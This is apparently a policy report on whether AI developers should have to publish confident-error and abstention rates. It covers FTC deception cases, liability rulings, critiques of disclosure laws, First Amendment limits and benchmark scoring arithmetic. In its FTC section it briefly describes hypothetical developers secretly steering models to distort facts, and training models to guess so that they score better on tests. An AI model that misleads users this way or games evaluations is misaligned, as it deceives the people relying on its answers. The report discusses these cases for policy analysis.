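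The final order, issued in August 2025, prohibits Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of its detection products unless the claims are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence and send the FTC compliance reports. CyberScoop reported that the company did not formally admit wrongdoing, but it had to send customers a letter the FTC drafted, which included the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims."

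Like Workado, other US advertisers generally need a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products. The hallucination rate in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra is such a claim, so OpenAI should hold evidence for it. But the rule does not require a company to publish its evidence. The company can withhold the kind of detail that Reuel and Hardy found missing, such as the number of test items, unless an investigator asks for it.

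Deception law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to publish less. Pieces advertised a precise error rate and faced an investigation. A competitor that called its product "highly reliable" would have given the state much less to test, and one that gave no rate would have given it even less. Silence can sometimes also be deceptive, if it leaves customers with a false impression created by the company's other marketing. But neither the Pieces case nor the Workado case was based on a failure to publish an error rate.

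### The FTC's proposed statement on suppressed accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory of deception about AI, and its commissioners voted 2-0 to seek comments on it (FTC, 2026). The proposal followed a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

The FTC's proposal argues that AI companies have represented in their marketing that their systems aim to give the best output that technology and resources allow. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal would then be deceiving its customers. The proposal's main examples are ideological, such as a developer that trains a model to distort facts in order to correct what it sees as historical injustices. The proposal also criticises Colorado's AI law, arguing that liability for discriminatory outcomes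 could push developers to alter accurate outputs without telling users.

This theory does not cover ordinary errors. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, points to footnote 46 of the proposal, which distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations caused by technological limits. Sayyed criticises much of the proposal but wants the FTC to keep and expand this distinction. The law firm Steptoe likewise concludes, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, that the FTC does not treat hallucinations alone as violations.

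The distinction is harder to apply to abstention. A model's ignorance of a fact is a technological limit, but how readily it guesses when unsure depends partly on how its developer trained it. Suppose a developer knew that a training change would produce more wrong answers but made it anyway because the model would also get more questions right. The resulting errors would come from both a limit and a design choice. Someone could argue that this developer had put test scores ahead of what users expect, although the FTC's examples suggest that the agency did not have this kind of case in mind. *A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan, quotes a passage in which the proposal also accepts that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against other aims, such as brevity and clarity.

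Part of the FTC's case is that people rarely check what AI systems tell them. The proposal says they don't check "over 90% of the time" and cites a Forbes article on research by Anthropic. The article's headline, as given in Sayyed's comment, refers to 91% of users, not 91% of occasions. Sayyed objects that the figure shows reliance on AI answers, not what people believe about how companies train their models. For confident errors, though, reliance matters more, because a false answer does the most harm to someone who does not check it.

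The FTC would let companies avoid liability by disclosing their other objectives clearly and prominently. A company could do that by describing what it designed the system to prioritise, without publishing any error rate. The proposal would therefore not require companies to disclose reliability figures, even if the FTC adopted it unchanged.

The FTC has apparently not adopted its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). At the end of August, a month after comments closed, the Federal Register entry still described the statement as proposed, with no effective date. No final version appears to have followed by early December. Even a final version would create no new legal duties by itself. A policy statement is the least binding tool the agency has, as the law firm BCLP explains in *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026).

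Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation oppose the proposal on free-speech grounds, but in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) they suggest that, under existing deception law, benchmarks could serve as evidence for claims developers already make. That would improve the figures companies choose to advertise, but it would not lead a company that makes no claims to publish any.

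The FTC can already demand unpublished figures under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to file reports even when it has not accused them of wrongdoing. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the agency used this power in September 2025 to question seven companies about their consumer chatbots, although that inquiry was about child safety. Sayyed suggests using it again to find out what AI companies promise and what consumers expect. The FTC could also use these orders to request counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but companies would send those counts to the FTC, not to the hospitals and patients who use their models.

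## The main positions on a mandate

No scholar, campaign group or legislator appears to have argued for or against a legal duty on AI developers to publish confident-error and abstention rates. The closest statement is in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a long survey of AI governance by Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), which says that for high-risk uses, regulators and industry standards "may require systems to document factuality evaluation results, abstention behavior" and incident reports. "May require" could equally be a forecast or a recommendation, and a company can document a result without publishing it.

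People have argued at length about related rules, such as disclosure of training data, mandatory audits and the FTC's proposed statement on suppressed accuracy. Their arguments provide premises for three positions on a mandate. The first is that every large developer should publicly report its confident-error and abstention rates. The second is that independent bodies should measure these rates, or that developers should report them only for particular uses. The third is that there should be no mandate. Few of these people fully hold any of the three positions, and some would reject the conclusion their premise is used to support.

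### Public reporting by every large developer

One argument for a general mandate is that buyers cannot easily measure error rates themselves. A hospital would need to ask two models roughly a thousand drug-dose questions each, and check every answer, to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one. Every other hospital would have to do the same, whereas a large developer can run such a test once and publish the result for all of them.

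Guha, Lawrence and colleagues support this premise in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, although their Stanford essay warns against rushing into heavy regulation of AI. They say disclosure can help when a buyer chooses between systems and when someone such as a doctor decides whether to follow a system's recommendation. In both cases, they argue, expected accuracy or the probability of error tells people more than facts about how the developer built the system. Researchers still cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training data. For example, Meta trained its Galactica model on selected scientific papers, but it still produced false scientific claims.

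The next premise is that voluntary figures are not comparable. Guha and colleagues point out that readers get much of a disclosure's value from comparing it with others, which requires companies to use the same terms and format. The large developers do not do this today, and the market does not obviously push them towards a common measure, since a developer that can choose its own formula has little reason to pick the least flattering one.

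The third premise, that developers leave unreported failures uncorrected, is the least secure of the three. It depends on buyers acting on the figures or developers fearing embarrassment. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave a hopeful version of it in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, saying that transparency gives companies an incentive to "race to the top" on safety and privacy. However, he was talking about good safeguards in general, not wrong answers.

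MacKenzie's group supports a bill by Representative Don Beyer that would direct the FTC, working with other federal bodies, to set disclosure requirements for the largest models. Beyer wants "some insight into how they're being trained and how they're being tested". The bipartisan bill's co-sponsors include Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill* (2026).

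The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model chatbot bill that would make companies publish "key user safety metrics" and let people sue over breaches of its disclosure provisions. A confident-error rate on medical questions would be a natural choice for such a metric, but this is an inference from the phrase.

New York legislators considered a weaker requirement in 2024, after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against state officials. Their bill would have required a warning that AI output may be wrong, and it appeared ready to pass, according to City & State's *Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session* (2024). The warning, like the one in Google's model cards, would not have included an error or abstention rate.

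Support for a disclosure requirement is therefore inferred from these proposals. Someone who wants buyers to see comparable test results should want errors and abstentions counted separately, because accuracy alone does not distinguish between them.

Limiting the mandate to large developers answers the common objection that reporting duties favour companies with big legal departments. Guha and colleagues note that when the federal government had to list its own uses of AI, large agencies managed it more easily than small ones, and that securities law places lighter requirements on smaller companies. But a developer's size is a poor guide to the harm its errors can cause, since a small company that sells software for writing clinical notes may make more dangerous errors than OpenAI, even if it makes fewer in total.

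### Independent measurement, or figures for particular uses

Someone could accept that buyers lack information and still doubt that a general error rate would provide it. A general-purpose model's error rate depends on which tasks a tester samples, and these can range from answering questions about contract law to fixing code or drafting wedding speeches.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) go further in their comments on the FTC's proposal. They say accuracy is easy to understand for a medical classifier, which has labelled data and known right answers, but they call the concept "incoherent" for a large language model as a whole. A single fact in a response can be right or wrong, but calling the model accurate makes no more sense to them than calling a search engine's algorithm accurate. In a comment that the think tank TechFreedom published on the same proposal, Sayyed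 accepts accuracy as a benchmark for factual queries, but not for questions with no single best answer for a regulator to find, such as a request for advice about a marriage.

Neither comment proposes reporting by use. This report infers that if a rate has meaning only for a defined set of factual questions, a regulator should choose a set that matters, such as drug doses or case law, and require figures for it. Jiang and colleagues come closest to proposing this, since their sentence about documentation covers only high-risk uses and they also call for domain-specific reliability audits.

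Guha and colleagues call this mistake "regulatory mismatch", meaning that a rule does little about the harm that prompted it. Their example is proposals to restrict language models to prevent bioweapons. Much of the information was already on Wikipedia, so controls on laboratories and materials might have done more. By the same reasoning, requiring developers to disclose a score on trivia questions would do little to prevent wrong drug doses. For medicine, the essay suggests that developers could be required to report how well a system performs for different groups, with doctors explaining the risks to patients.

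A rule limited to products sold for medical use would not cover a patient at home who asks a general chatbot about a dose. The EU's AI Act will leave the same gap. A regulator could define medical use by what people ask instead of what the company sells, and require the developer of a popular chatbot to report its results on health questions. This would keep the narrow test but give it much of the reach of a general mandate.

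The case for independent measurement rests on a separate premise, that outsiders cannot rely on figures they cannot check. Guha and colleagues argue that a disclosure works best when people can understand it, act on it and verify it. Self-reporting can fail even without a commercial motive. A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection did not count its facial scanning as AI.

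It is less clear who would measure these rates. Guha and colleagues say that no US agency is well placed or well funded enough to audit AI, and that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. It is also notoriously difficult to ensure that private auditors are independent and accurate. Guha and colleagues recommend exploring ways to oversee third-party audits and advise against creating a new super-agency.

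Those doubts concern AI audits in general, and error rates are easier to audit than most things. A tester only has to ask the model questions and grade the answers. Artificial Analysis already does this for dozens of models without seeing the developers' internal records. A law could add stable funding that does not come from developers, testing before release, and samples of real conversations with personal details removed. Even an independent official tester would still have to choose the questions, and the meaning of the resulting rate would depend on that choice.

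### No mandate: deception law, competition and liability

Sayyed makes much of the case for relying on existing law. When a company makes an express claim that could be proved false, such as that its system matches clinical baselines, the FTC can apply ordinary deception law "without modification". He also cites the agency's long-standing policy that market incentives restrain deception when a product is cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate. He argues that many AI services are cheap and in constant use, and that anyone can compare them side by side or look up benchmark results almost as soon as a model appears.

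Sayyed makes that point about when the FTC should hesitate to sue, so extending it to a disclosure mandate is an inference. It fits some of the evidence, since Artificial Analysis published Gemini 4 Argon's good result without any law requiring it. But he concedes that some outputs are harder for consumers to evaluate. Confident errors are among the hardest, and the users who can't spot them are the ones who need the warning.

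Liability for false output could fill part of this gap, and courts have begun to apply it. In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, in one case opening with a flat "Yes". According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they made claims found in none of the linked sources. It also rejected Google's argument that users could check the results. The order is a temporary injunction, and Google has said it will appeal. Stanciuc's *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026) notes that the ruling, if it stands, could extend to every AI answer engine.

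In a US case at an earlier stage, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, which allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault against him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. She applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions for later. Her ruling does not find Google liable.

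To win a libel case in the US, a public figure like Starbuck has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. That is hard to prove when no employee wrote or read the statement. Starbuck makes the unusual allegation that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and he says he learned this from the chatbot. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this allegation as a theory of actual malice. The judge called the theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence.

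Businesses that deploy chatbots face claims too. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making these businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy.

But liability deals with one false statement at a time. A publisher that an AI summary calls a scam may well find out and sue, but a patient who takes a wrong dose may never trace the harm to a chatbot. Customers also can't learn from a judgment how often to expect an error. In response to the Munich ruling, Google said it works to ensure that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate, which could mean an error rate of 10% or 0.1%.

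Liability could also burden developers more than a reporting duty would. Techdirt expects that some chatbot companies might leave countries that follow the Munich court, since no one can guarantee that a model will make no errors. The security expert Bruce Schneier has warned that liability could make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable. A disclosure mandate would let these companies keep operating with a known error rate.

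Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give AI developers immunity from civil suits in exchange for disclosure, according to VentureBeat. To qualify, developers would have to publish a model card with their evaluation methods, performance metrics and limitations, along with the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and its known failure modes. They would also have to update these documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw. The act includes the disclosure that supporters of a mandate want, but gives up the lawsuits that opponents rely on as an alternative. People harmed by a wrong answer could have better information but less chance of compensation.

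### Three ways a disclosure rule can fail

Opponents of a mandate can also argue that disclosure rules often achieve little. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three "disclosure fallacies" in laws about training data. They do not discuss error rates, and they want better mandates rather than none, so using their argument against a mandate on error rates is an inference.

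One objection to a mandate is that it could leave a specification gap, in which the law demands information that cannot serve its stated purpose. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to say whether their training data includes personal information. People who want to know whether a model was trained on their own data would need a way to look it up, which no current law requires. Similarly, a patient could learn from an error rate how often a model is wrong on average, but not whether a particular answer is wrong.

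The enforcement gap is the difference between what the rules require and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues take their evidence from US food labels, which campaigners for AI "nutrition labels" cite as a model. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

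Violations of AB 2013 would probably cost up to $2,500 each, while an honest disclosure could help someone bring a much larger copyright or privacy claim. A developer might therefore rationally stay silent and risk the fine. A developer could likewise withhold a high error rate on drug doses, because an injured patient could use it in a lawsuit.

Finally, there is an impact gap when accurate information changes nothing. For disclosure to work, people have to understand the information and have an alternative to switch to, and their choices have to push companies in the intended direction. Federal home loans come with 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers without stopping predatory lending. When a US law required labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting it was less risky for companies than leaving it out.

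Two of these gaps look narrower for error rates than for training data. Outsiders can rarely confirm what a developer trained a model on by examining the finished model, but they can rerun a test if they have its questions, instructions and grading rules. Consumers also have alternatives. Shen and colleagues worry that nearly all developers train on as much of the internet as they can, which leaves consumers little choice. Error rates vary far more, as the difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience shows.

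As remedies, Shen and colleagues propose a clear goal, a responsible agency with enough resources, proportionate penalties and a common reporting format. They would also write the disclosures for journalists, researchers and nonprofits who can interpret them, rather than for the average consumer. Their argument counts against a mandate only if legislators are unlikely to adopt these remedies. The food-label record gives some reason to think they are unlikely to, at least in the United States.

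### Harms that an accuracy figure misses

Another objection is that error rates draw attention to the wrong thing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that European data protection authorities, developers and benchmark companies have come to treat accuracy as the cure for hallucination. Their own list of hallucinations goes well beyond false facts to include flattery, oversimplification, and what they call consensus illusion, where a model presents one view of a disputed matter as if everyone agreed. A model could answer every question on SimpleQA correctly and still do all of these.

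They also describe an "accuracy paradox". As a model becomes more accurate, users trust it more and check it less, so the remaining errors do more damage. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and its users check half its answers, catching every error they check. They end up believing a false answer 5% of the time. If a better model is wrong only 6% of the time but its users check just one answer in ten, they believe a false answer 5.4% of the time. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much less people check a more accurate model.

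Li and colleagues favour models that express uncertainty, more transparency, and oversight by several kinds of institution, and they do not oppose better accuracy. Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to a rule about accuracy alone than to one about confident errors and abstentions, which show whether the model warned the user. It still supports the worry that, under a mandate, everyone could focus on the official error rate while flattery and false consensus go unmeasured.

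### US limits on compelled speech

A US mandate would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in commercial settings. In *NIFLA* (2018), the Court kept that exception narrow.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF set out three levels of scrutiny that a technology disclosure law might face. Courts are most lenient when the disclosure is part of a wider regulatory system that is not mainly about speech. The *Zauderer* standard applies to factual commercial disclosures. Mandates closely tied to protected expression face a much stricter test. Error rates for an AI medical device might qualify for the most lenient review, since the state already regulates the device. A general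 chatbot is a harder case because its whole function is to produce text.

The three groups think a suitably tailored requirement to publish model cards could survive First Amendment review. But they conclude that a legal requirement to report benchmark results would probably raise First Amendment concerns today, because benchmarks have persistent flaws, including uncertainty about whether they measure what they are supposed to. They expect that this could change once the field has well-established, widely accepted tests.

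Elsewhere in the same comment, though, the groups list a model's performance on a published, peer-reviewed benchmark among the facts a law might make a company disclose. The two passages are compatible if the objection is to the state's choice of measure and not to disclosing the score. In that case, a rule requiring the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on a named test would be easier to defend than one requiring a company to publish its "hallucination rate". A compulsory statement that the model is unreliable would be harder still to defend. The groups cite a 2015 ruling on conflict minerals, in which an appeals court objected to making a company "publicly condemn itself".

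Sayyed similarly argues that the FTC's proposal could avoid the constitutional problem if it were limited to accurate, factual disclosure. Neither comment deals with a duty to publish error rates, and the groups describe parts of the law as unsettled. The objection also applies only in the US, so it would not stop the EU from naming a metric in its accuracy standard.

### Four factual questions

This disagreement is partly about values, such as how far a state should go in telling companies what to publish, and partly about four questions of fact.

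- Do error and abstention figures tell a user anything? A general mandate needs at least one figure that carries over from test questions to ordinary use. If results carry over only within a field such as medicine, the case for reporting by use is stronger.
- Can a developer improve its reported rate without making the model more reliable, as food companies met the sesame rule by adding sesame to their labels? If this is easy, self-reported figures are worth little, and independent testers would need questions that developers cannot prepare for.
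- What has happened where regulators already require reliability figures? Medical devices and credit scoring offer a longer record than AI does, and could show whether the failures of food labelling are typical.
- Would a mandate change how developers train their models? Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing over abstaining. If a compulsory error rate made guessing costly, it could help even the patients who never read it.

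## Which error and abstention figures tell a user something

A hospital that lets staff rely on a model's answers about drug doses accepts some wrong answers in return for many quick right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the model errs and how much harm its errors do. An error does far more harm here than in a pub quiz, because a wrong dose can kill. A published figure is useful if people with such different stakes can each apply it to their own decision.

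### The penalty for an error and the threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, an abstention is worth nothing, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average value of answering is

p − (1 − p) × c

Abstaining is worth 0, so answering pays only when p is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

p > c / (1 + c)

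If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, c is 1 and the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If an error does four times as much harm, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. At nine times, the threshold is 90%.

The formula also works in reverse. A confidence threshold t corresponds to a penalty of

c = t / (1 − t)

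OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination proposes stating this penalty in a test's instructions. For example, the instructions would ask for answers only above 75% confidence and state that a wrong answer loses 3 points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. A right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, where t is the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, which is equivalent to earning 1 point and losing about 5.7.

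A model told the penalty for a wrong answer may still answer when it should abstain, because its estimate of its own chance of being right may be wrong. In an example from the OpenAI paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Scoring an abstention as 0 is also a simplification. If a nurse then has to spend ten minutes reaching a pharmacist, the abstention should carry a penalty too, which lowers the confidence threshold for answering. With a penalty of 4 points for an error and half a point for an abstention, answering is the better choice above 70% confidence instead of 80%.

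### What each rate leaves out

Wrong answers and abstentions lower accuracy equally, so accuracy is the right figure only for users who aren't harmed by errors, perhaps because they check every answer anyway.

The overall error rate has the opposite weakness. It shows how often a question leads to a wrong answer but not how often it leads to a useful one, so a model that always abstains has a perfect rate of 0%. The answer rate shows how often the model responds but not whether its responses are right.

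The error rate when answering is closest to what a reader of an answer wants to know, which is the chance that the answer is wrong. Readers can also compare it directly with their own stakes. On average, a model's answers do more good than harm when this rate is below 1 / (1 + c), where c is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. The example model from the start of this report, which answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly and abstains on 15, is wrong in 29% of its answers. That is good enough if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because the limit is then 50%, but not if it does four times as much, which lowers the limit to 20%. The rate doesn't show how many questions the model declined, so a model that answers only the easiest tenth of them could do very well on it.

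The error share of misses is much harder to use. It gives the chance of a wrong answer on questions the model fails to get right, but a user can't tell in advance whether their question is one of those. The figure can also rise when the model improves. If the example model learns the answers to ten questions it used to abstain on, and nothing else changes, its figures move as follows.

| | Before | After |
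|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, abstained | 60, 25, 15 | 70, 25, 5 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Overall error rate | 25% | 25% |
| Error rate when answering | 29% | 26% |
| Error share of misses | 62.5% | 83% |
| Answer rate | 85% | 95% |

No user is worse off after the change, yet the error share of misses has risen by 21 percentage points. A model that knows very little can do well on the same measure by abstaining. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that few people would choose as a source of facts, as having the lowest error share on AA-Omniscience, at 1%.

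The figure measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer, which researchers may want to know. But even specialist writers misread it. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes it as wrong answers divided by total answers and reports a rate of 88% for a model with 54% accuracy. A model that gets 54% of the questions right can't get more than 46% wrong. Under the benchmark's actual formula, an 88% rate means the model was wrong on about 40% of all questions, less than half of what the article's description implies.

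Two of the rates are enough to work out the others. If a user knows the answer rate and the error rate when answering, the model's value per 100 questions is

answers given × (1 − error rate when answering × (1 + c))

If each wrong answer loses one point (c = 1), the example model scores 85 × (1 − 0.294 × 2), or 35 points, the same as 60 right answers minus 25 wrong ones. Each user can choose their own c.

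### A ranking that depends on the cost of an error

A net score already includes this calculation, using a penalty the publisher chose. AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Users for whom a wrong answer is more or less harmful than this penalty implies may need a different ranking.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon are a real example. A hospital could choose between them, since Carbon has been on general sale since November 10, as Franzen reported in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026). The table scores both models under several penalties for a wrong answer, using the shares calculated earlier from the benchmark's current version. Fable got 68% right and about 22% wrong, while Carbon got 58.6% right and 4.6% wrong.

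| Cost of an error (c) | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 4 | 80% | −20 | 40 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

Fable has the higher accuracy, and it stays ahead while errors are cheap. The scores are equal when

68 − 22c = 58.6 − 4.6c

which gives a cost of about 0.54. Artificial Analysis rounds its figures, so the true crossing point could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.60. Above it Carbon is the better choice, and for most professional uses an error surely costs more than half of what a right answer earns.

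At a penalty of 4 points per error, a user would do better to ignore all of Fable's answers to such questions than to accept them all unchecked. For Carbon, this happens at a penalty of about 13 points. These scores assume that neither model changes its behaviour. A model told that the penalty is nine points might abstain more, and Fable might then do better than the table suggests.

A net score can also make very different models look alike. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon a net score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra a net score of 43 on the benchmark's first version. Argon was right on 50% of the questions and Astra on 63%. Of the questions they didn't get right, Argon answered 15% incorrectly and Astra 51%, so Argon was wrong on about 7.5% of all questions and Astra on about 19%. A user who checks every answer would get more from Astra. But if a wrong answer harms a user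 four times as much as a right answer helps, Argon would score about 20 and Astra about −13.

A net score, which subtracts a penalty for wrong answers, is informative for users who would choose the same penalty, but its publisher can't know who those users are. Publishing the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions would let readers apply their own penalty.

### Figures that use the model's confidence

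None of these rates shows which of a model's answers are more trustworthy than others. A model that attaches a probability to each answer is more useful, because a hospital could accept the answers above a threshold it chose and send the rest to a pharmacist.

The fullest description is a curve that plots error rate against answer rate. To draw it, a tester ranks the answers by confidence, keeps only those above a cutoff, and records how many remain and how many of those are wrong. Repeating this with higher cutoffs gives the rest of the curve. If confidence predicts correctness, the error rate falls as the answer rate falls.

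Calibration error measures in one number how closely stated confidence matches results. The tester groups answers with similar stated confidence, finds the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting them by group size. The Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the result for each answer, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, and averages the squares. Lower scores are better on both measures.

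Three invented models show how these figures differ. Each answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

- Model X states 60% confidence every time.
- Model Y states 90% on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right.
- Model Z gives the same answers as Y but states 100% wherever Y states 90%.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 5 points |
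| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.155 |
| Error rate on all answers | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Error rate on the most confident half | 40% | 10% | 10% |

Calibration error doesn't distinguish X from Y, even though only Y's confidence identifies a set of fairly reliable answers. It even ranks X above Z. It also treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, but only overconfidence produces confident errors.

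The Brier score separates X from Y, but it combines two qualities in one number. Terven and colleagues point out that a better Brier score does not by itself prove better calibration. Z, for example, is less well calibrated than X but has a better score. Z also makes five errors while claiming certainty, and its Brier score barely differs from Y's. The score also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and states 95% confidence every time has a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than Y's, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

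The curve avoids most of these problems but is harder to read. It depends only on whether higher confidence goes with more right answers, not on whether the percentages are correct, so a user of Z who took "100%" literally would get no warning from it. It also doesn't show which cutoff a product uses.

Two points on the curve are sometimes enough to show which system a user should prefer. Terven and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which answers to release from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. One used the model's own estimate that an answer was true, adjusted to fit past results. The other used a separately trained checker. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the checker raised the average answer rate from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate when answering from 23.0% to 14.5%. Nearly every user would prefer the checker, however serious an error would be for them, because it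 released more answers and a smaller share of them were wrong.

Publishing more of this information would sometimes take little extra work. For HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, Artificial Analysis already asks each model for a confidence score with every answer, but it reports only how many answers are right.

For most chatbot users, though, calibration figures have little practical use, because ordinary answers don't come with a confidence percentage. The figures matter to companies whose products display confidence scores or use them to hold back doubtful answers.

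### A rate belongs to its question set

Errors made up 15% of Gemini 4 Argon's misses at the end of September 2026. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis launched on October 27, they make up 4%. A buyer who saw only the two figures might conclude that Google had removed most of the model's errors in a month.

The benchmark changed more than the model is known to have. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the easiest questions and those it had already made public, added new ones, and revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. Most models' net scores changed little. The average drop across models was 2 points and the median was 0.6. Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46. Argon's much larger change in error share has no published explanation.

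One possible cause is that faulty questions were repaired. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer gets marked wrong. This matters little for a model that errs on 22% of questions, but Argon erred on only about 7.5% in the first version, so a few percent of faulty questions could have produced a large part of its apparent errors. Another possible cause is the change of grader, from a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash at the benchmark's launch to GPT-5.6 Luna now. Google may also have updated Argon, which only selected users could access in September. Without the marks for individual questions, outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed.

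Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Still, a rule that required only "the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate" would have allowed Google to accurately report either 15% or 4%.

Theory also suggests that rates should vary with the questions. According to the OpenAI paper, if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The same reasoning applies to other facts of this kind. Later training can change this, for example by teaching the model to abstain. But a test on famous people's birthdays would still measure something different from a test on obscure people's, and the same is true of common and rare drugs.

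The hospital's main worry is whether a threshold that works on one set of questions works on another. Terven and colleagues tested this by taking their checker, which had helped on trivia, and applying it without readjustment to NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. The checker still did better than the model's own confidence estimate. But under the study's penalties, which corresponded to thresholds of 65% and 85%, it scored worse on average than a system that always abstained. Some of the gap may come from the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer and can therefore reject valid wording. The test also used only one, fairly small model.

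The close agreement between results on AA-Omniscience's public and private questions indicates that results carry over between sets of very similar questions. The evidence that they carry over from general knowledge to a particular profession is much weaker. Artificial Analysis itself recommends choosing models by what the use requires, not by general performance, because models' results vary between subjects. This favours figures for particular uses over one general rate.

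### Search, long answers and agent tasks

Closed-book tests measure what a model has stored, but many products now search the web or read a customer's documents before answering. Search can supply facts the model lacks, and it can also introduce errors that closed-book tests can't detect, such as relying on a bad page or attributing to a source something it doesn't contain. The Munich court found that Google's AI Overviews had made the second kind of error.

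Closed-book results remain relevant to such products. Jackson and colleagues describe a chat application in which models with little stored knowledge produced poorer results than models with more. Abstention may matter too, because a model that would abstain when answering from memory can run a search instead, whereas a model that would guess may answer without searching. But nobody can calculate the error rate with search from the rate without it, so if a hospital's tool looks up doses in a drug database, someone has to test it with the database connected.

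The error rate for long answers depends on whether it is counted per sentence or per answer. If a model writes a 20-sentence summary and each sentence independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of its summaries will contain at least one error. A developer could publish 2% or 33%. In practice errors tend to cluster, which would lower the second figure, but the two would still differ. A doctor who reads whole summaries needs the rate per summary, ideally limited to errors that could affect treatment. Abstention is also harder to see in a long answer, because a model can leave out a low-confidence claim without indicating the omission.

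For agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, the unit to score is the whole task. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, gives agents 120 legal tasks, such as writing a memo from a folder of case documents. One AI judge lists statements that may be false, and a second checks each of them against the documents. If the second judge confirms even one serious false statement, the task scores zero. For a lawyer who has to sign the memo, this is a more useful measure than the share of sentences that are correct.

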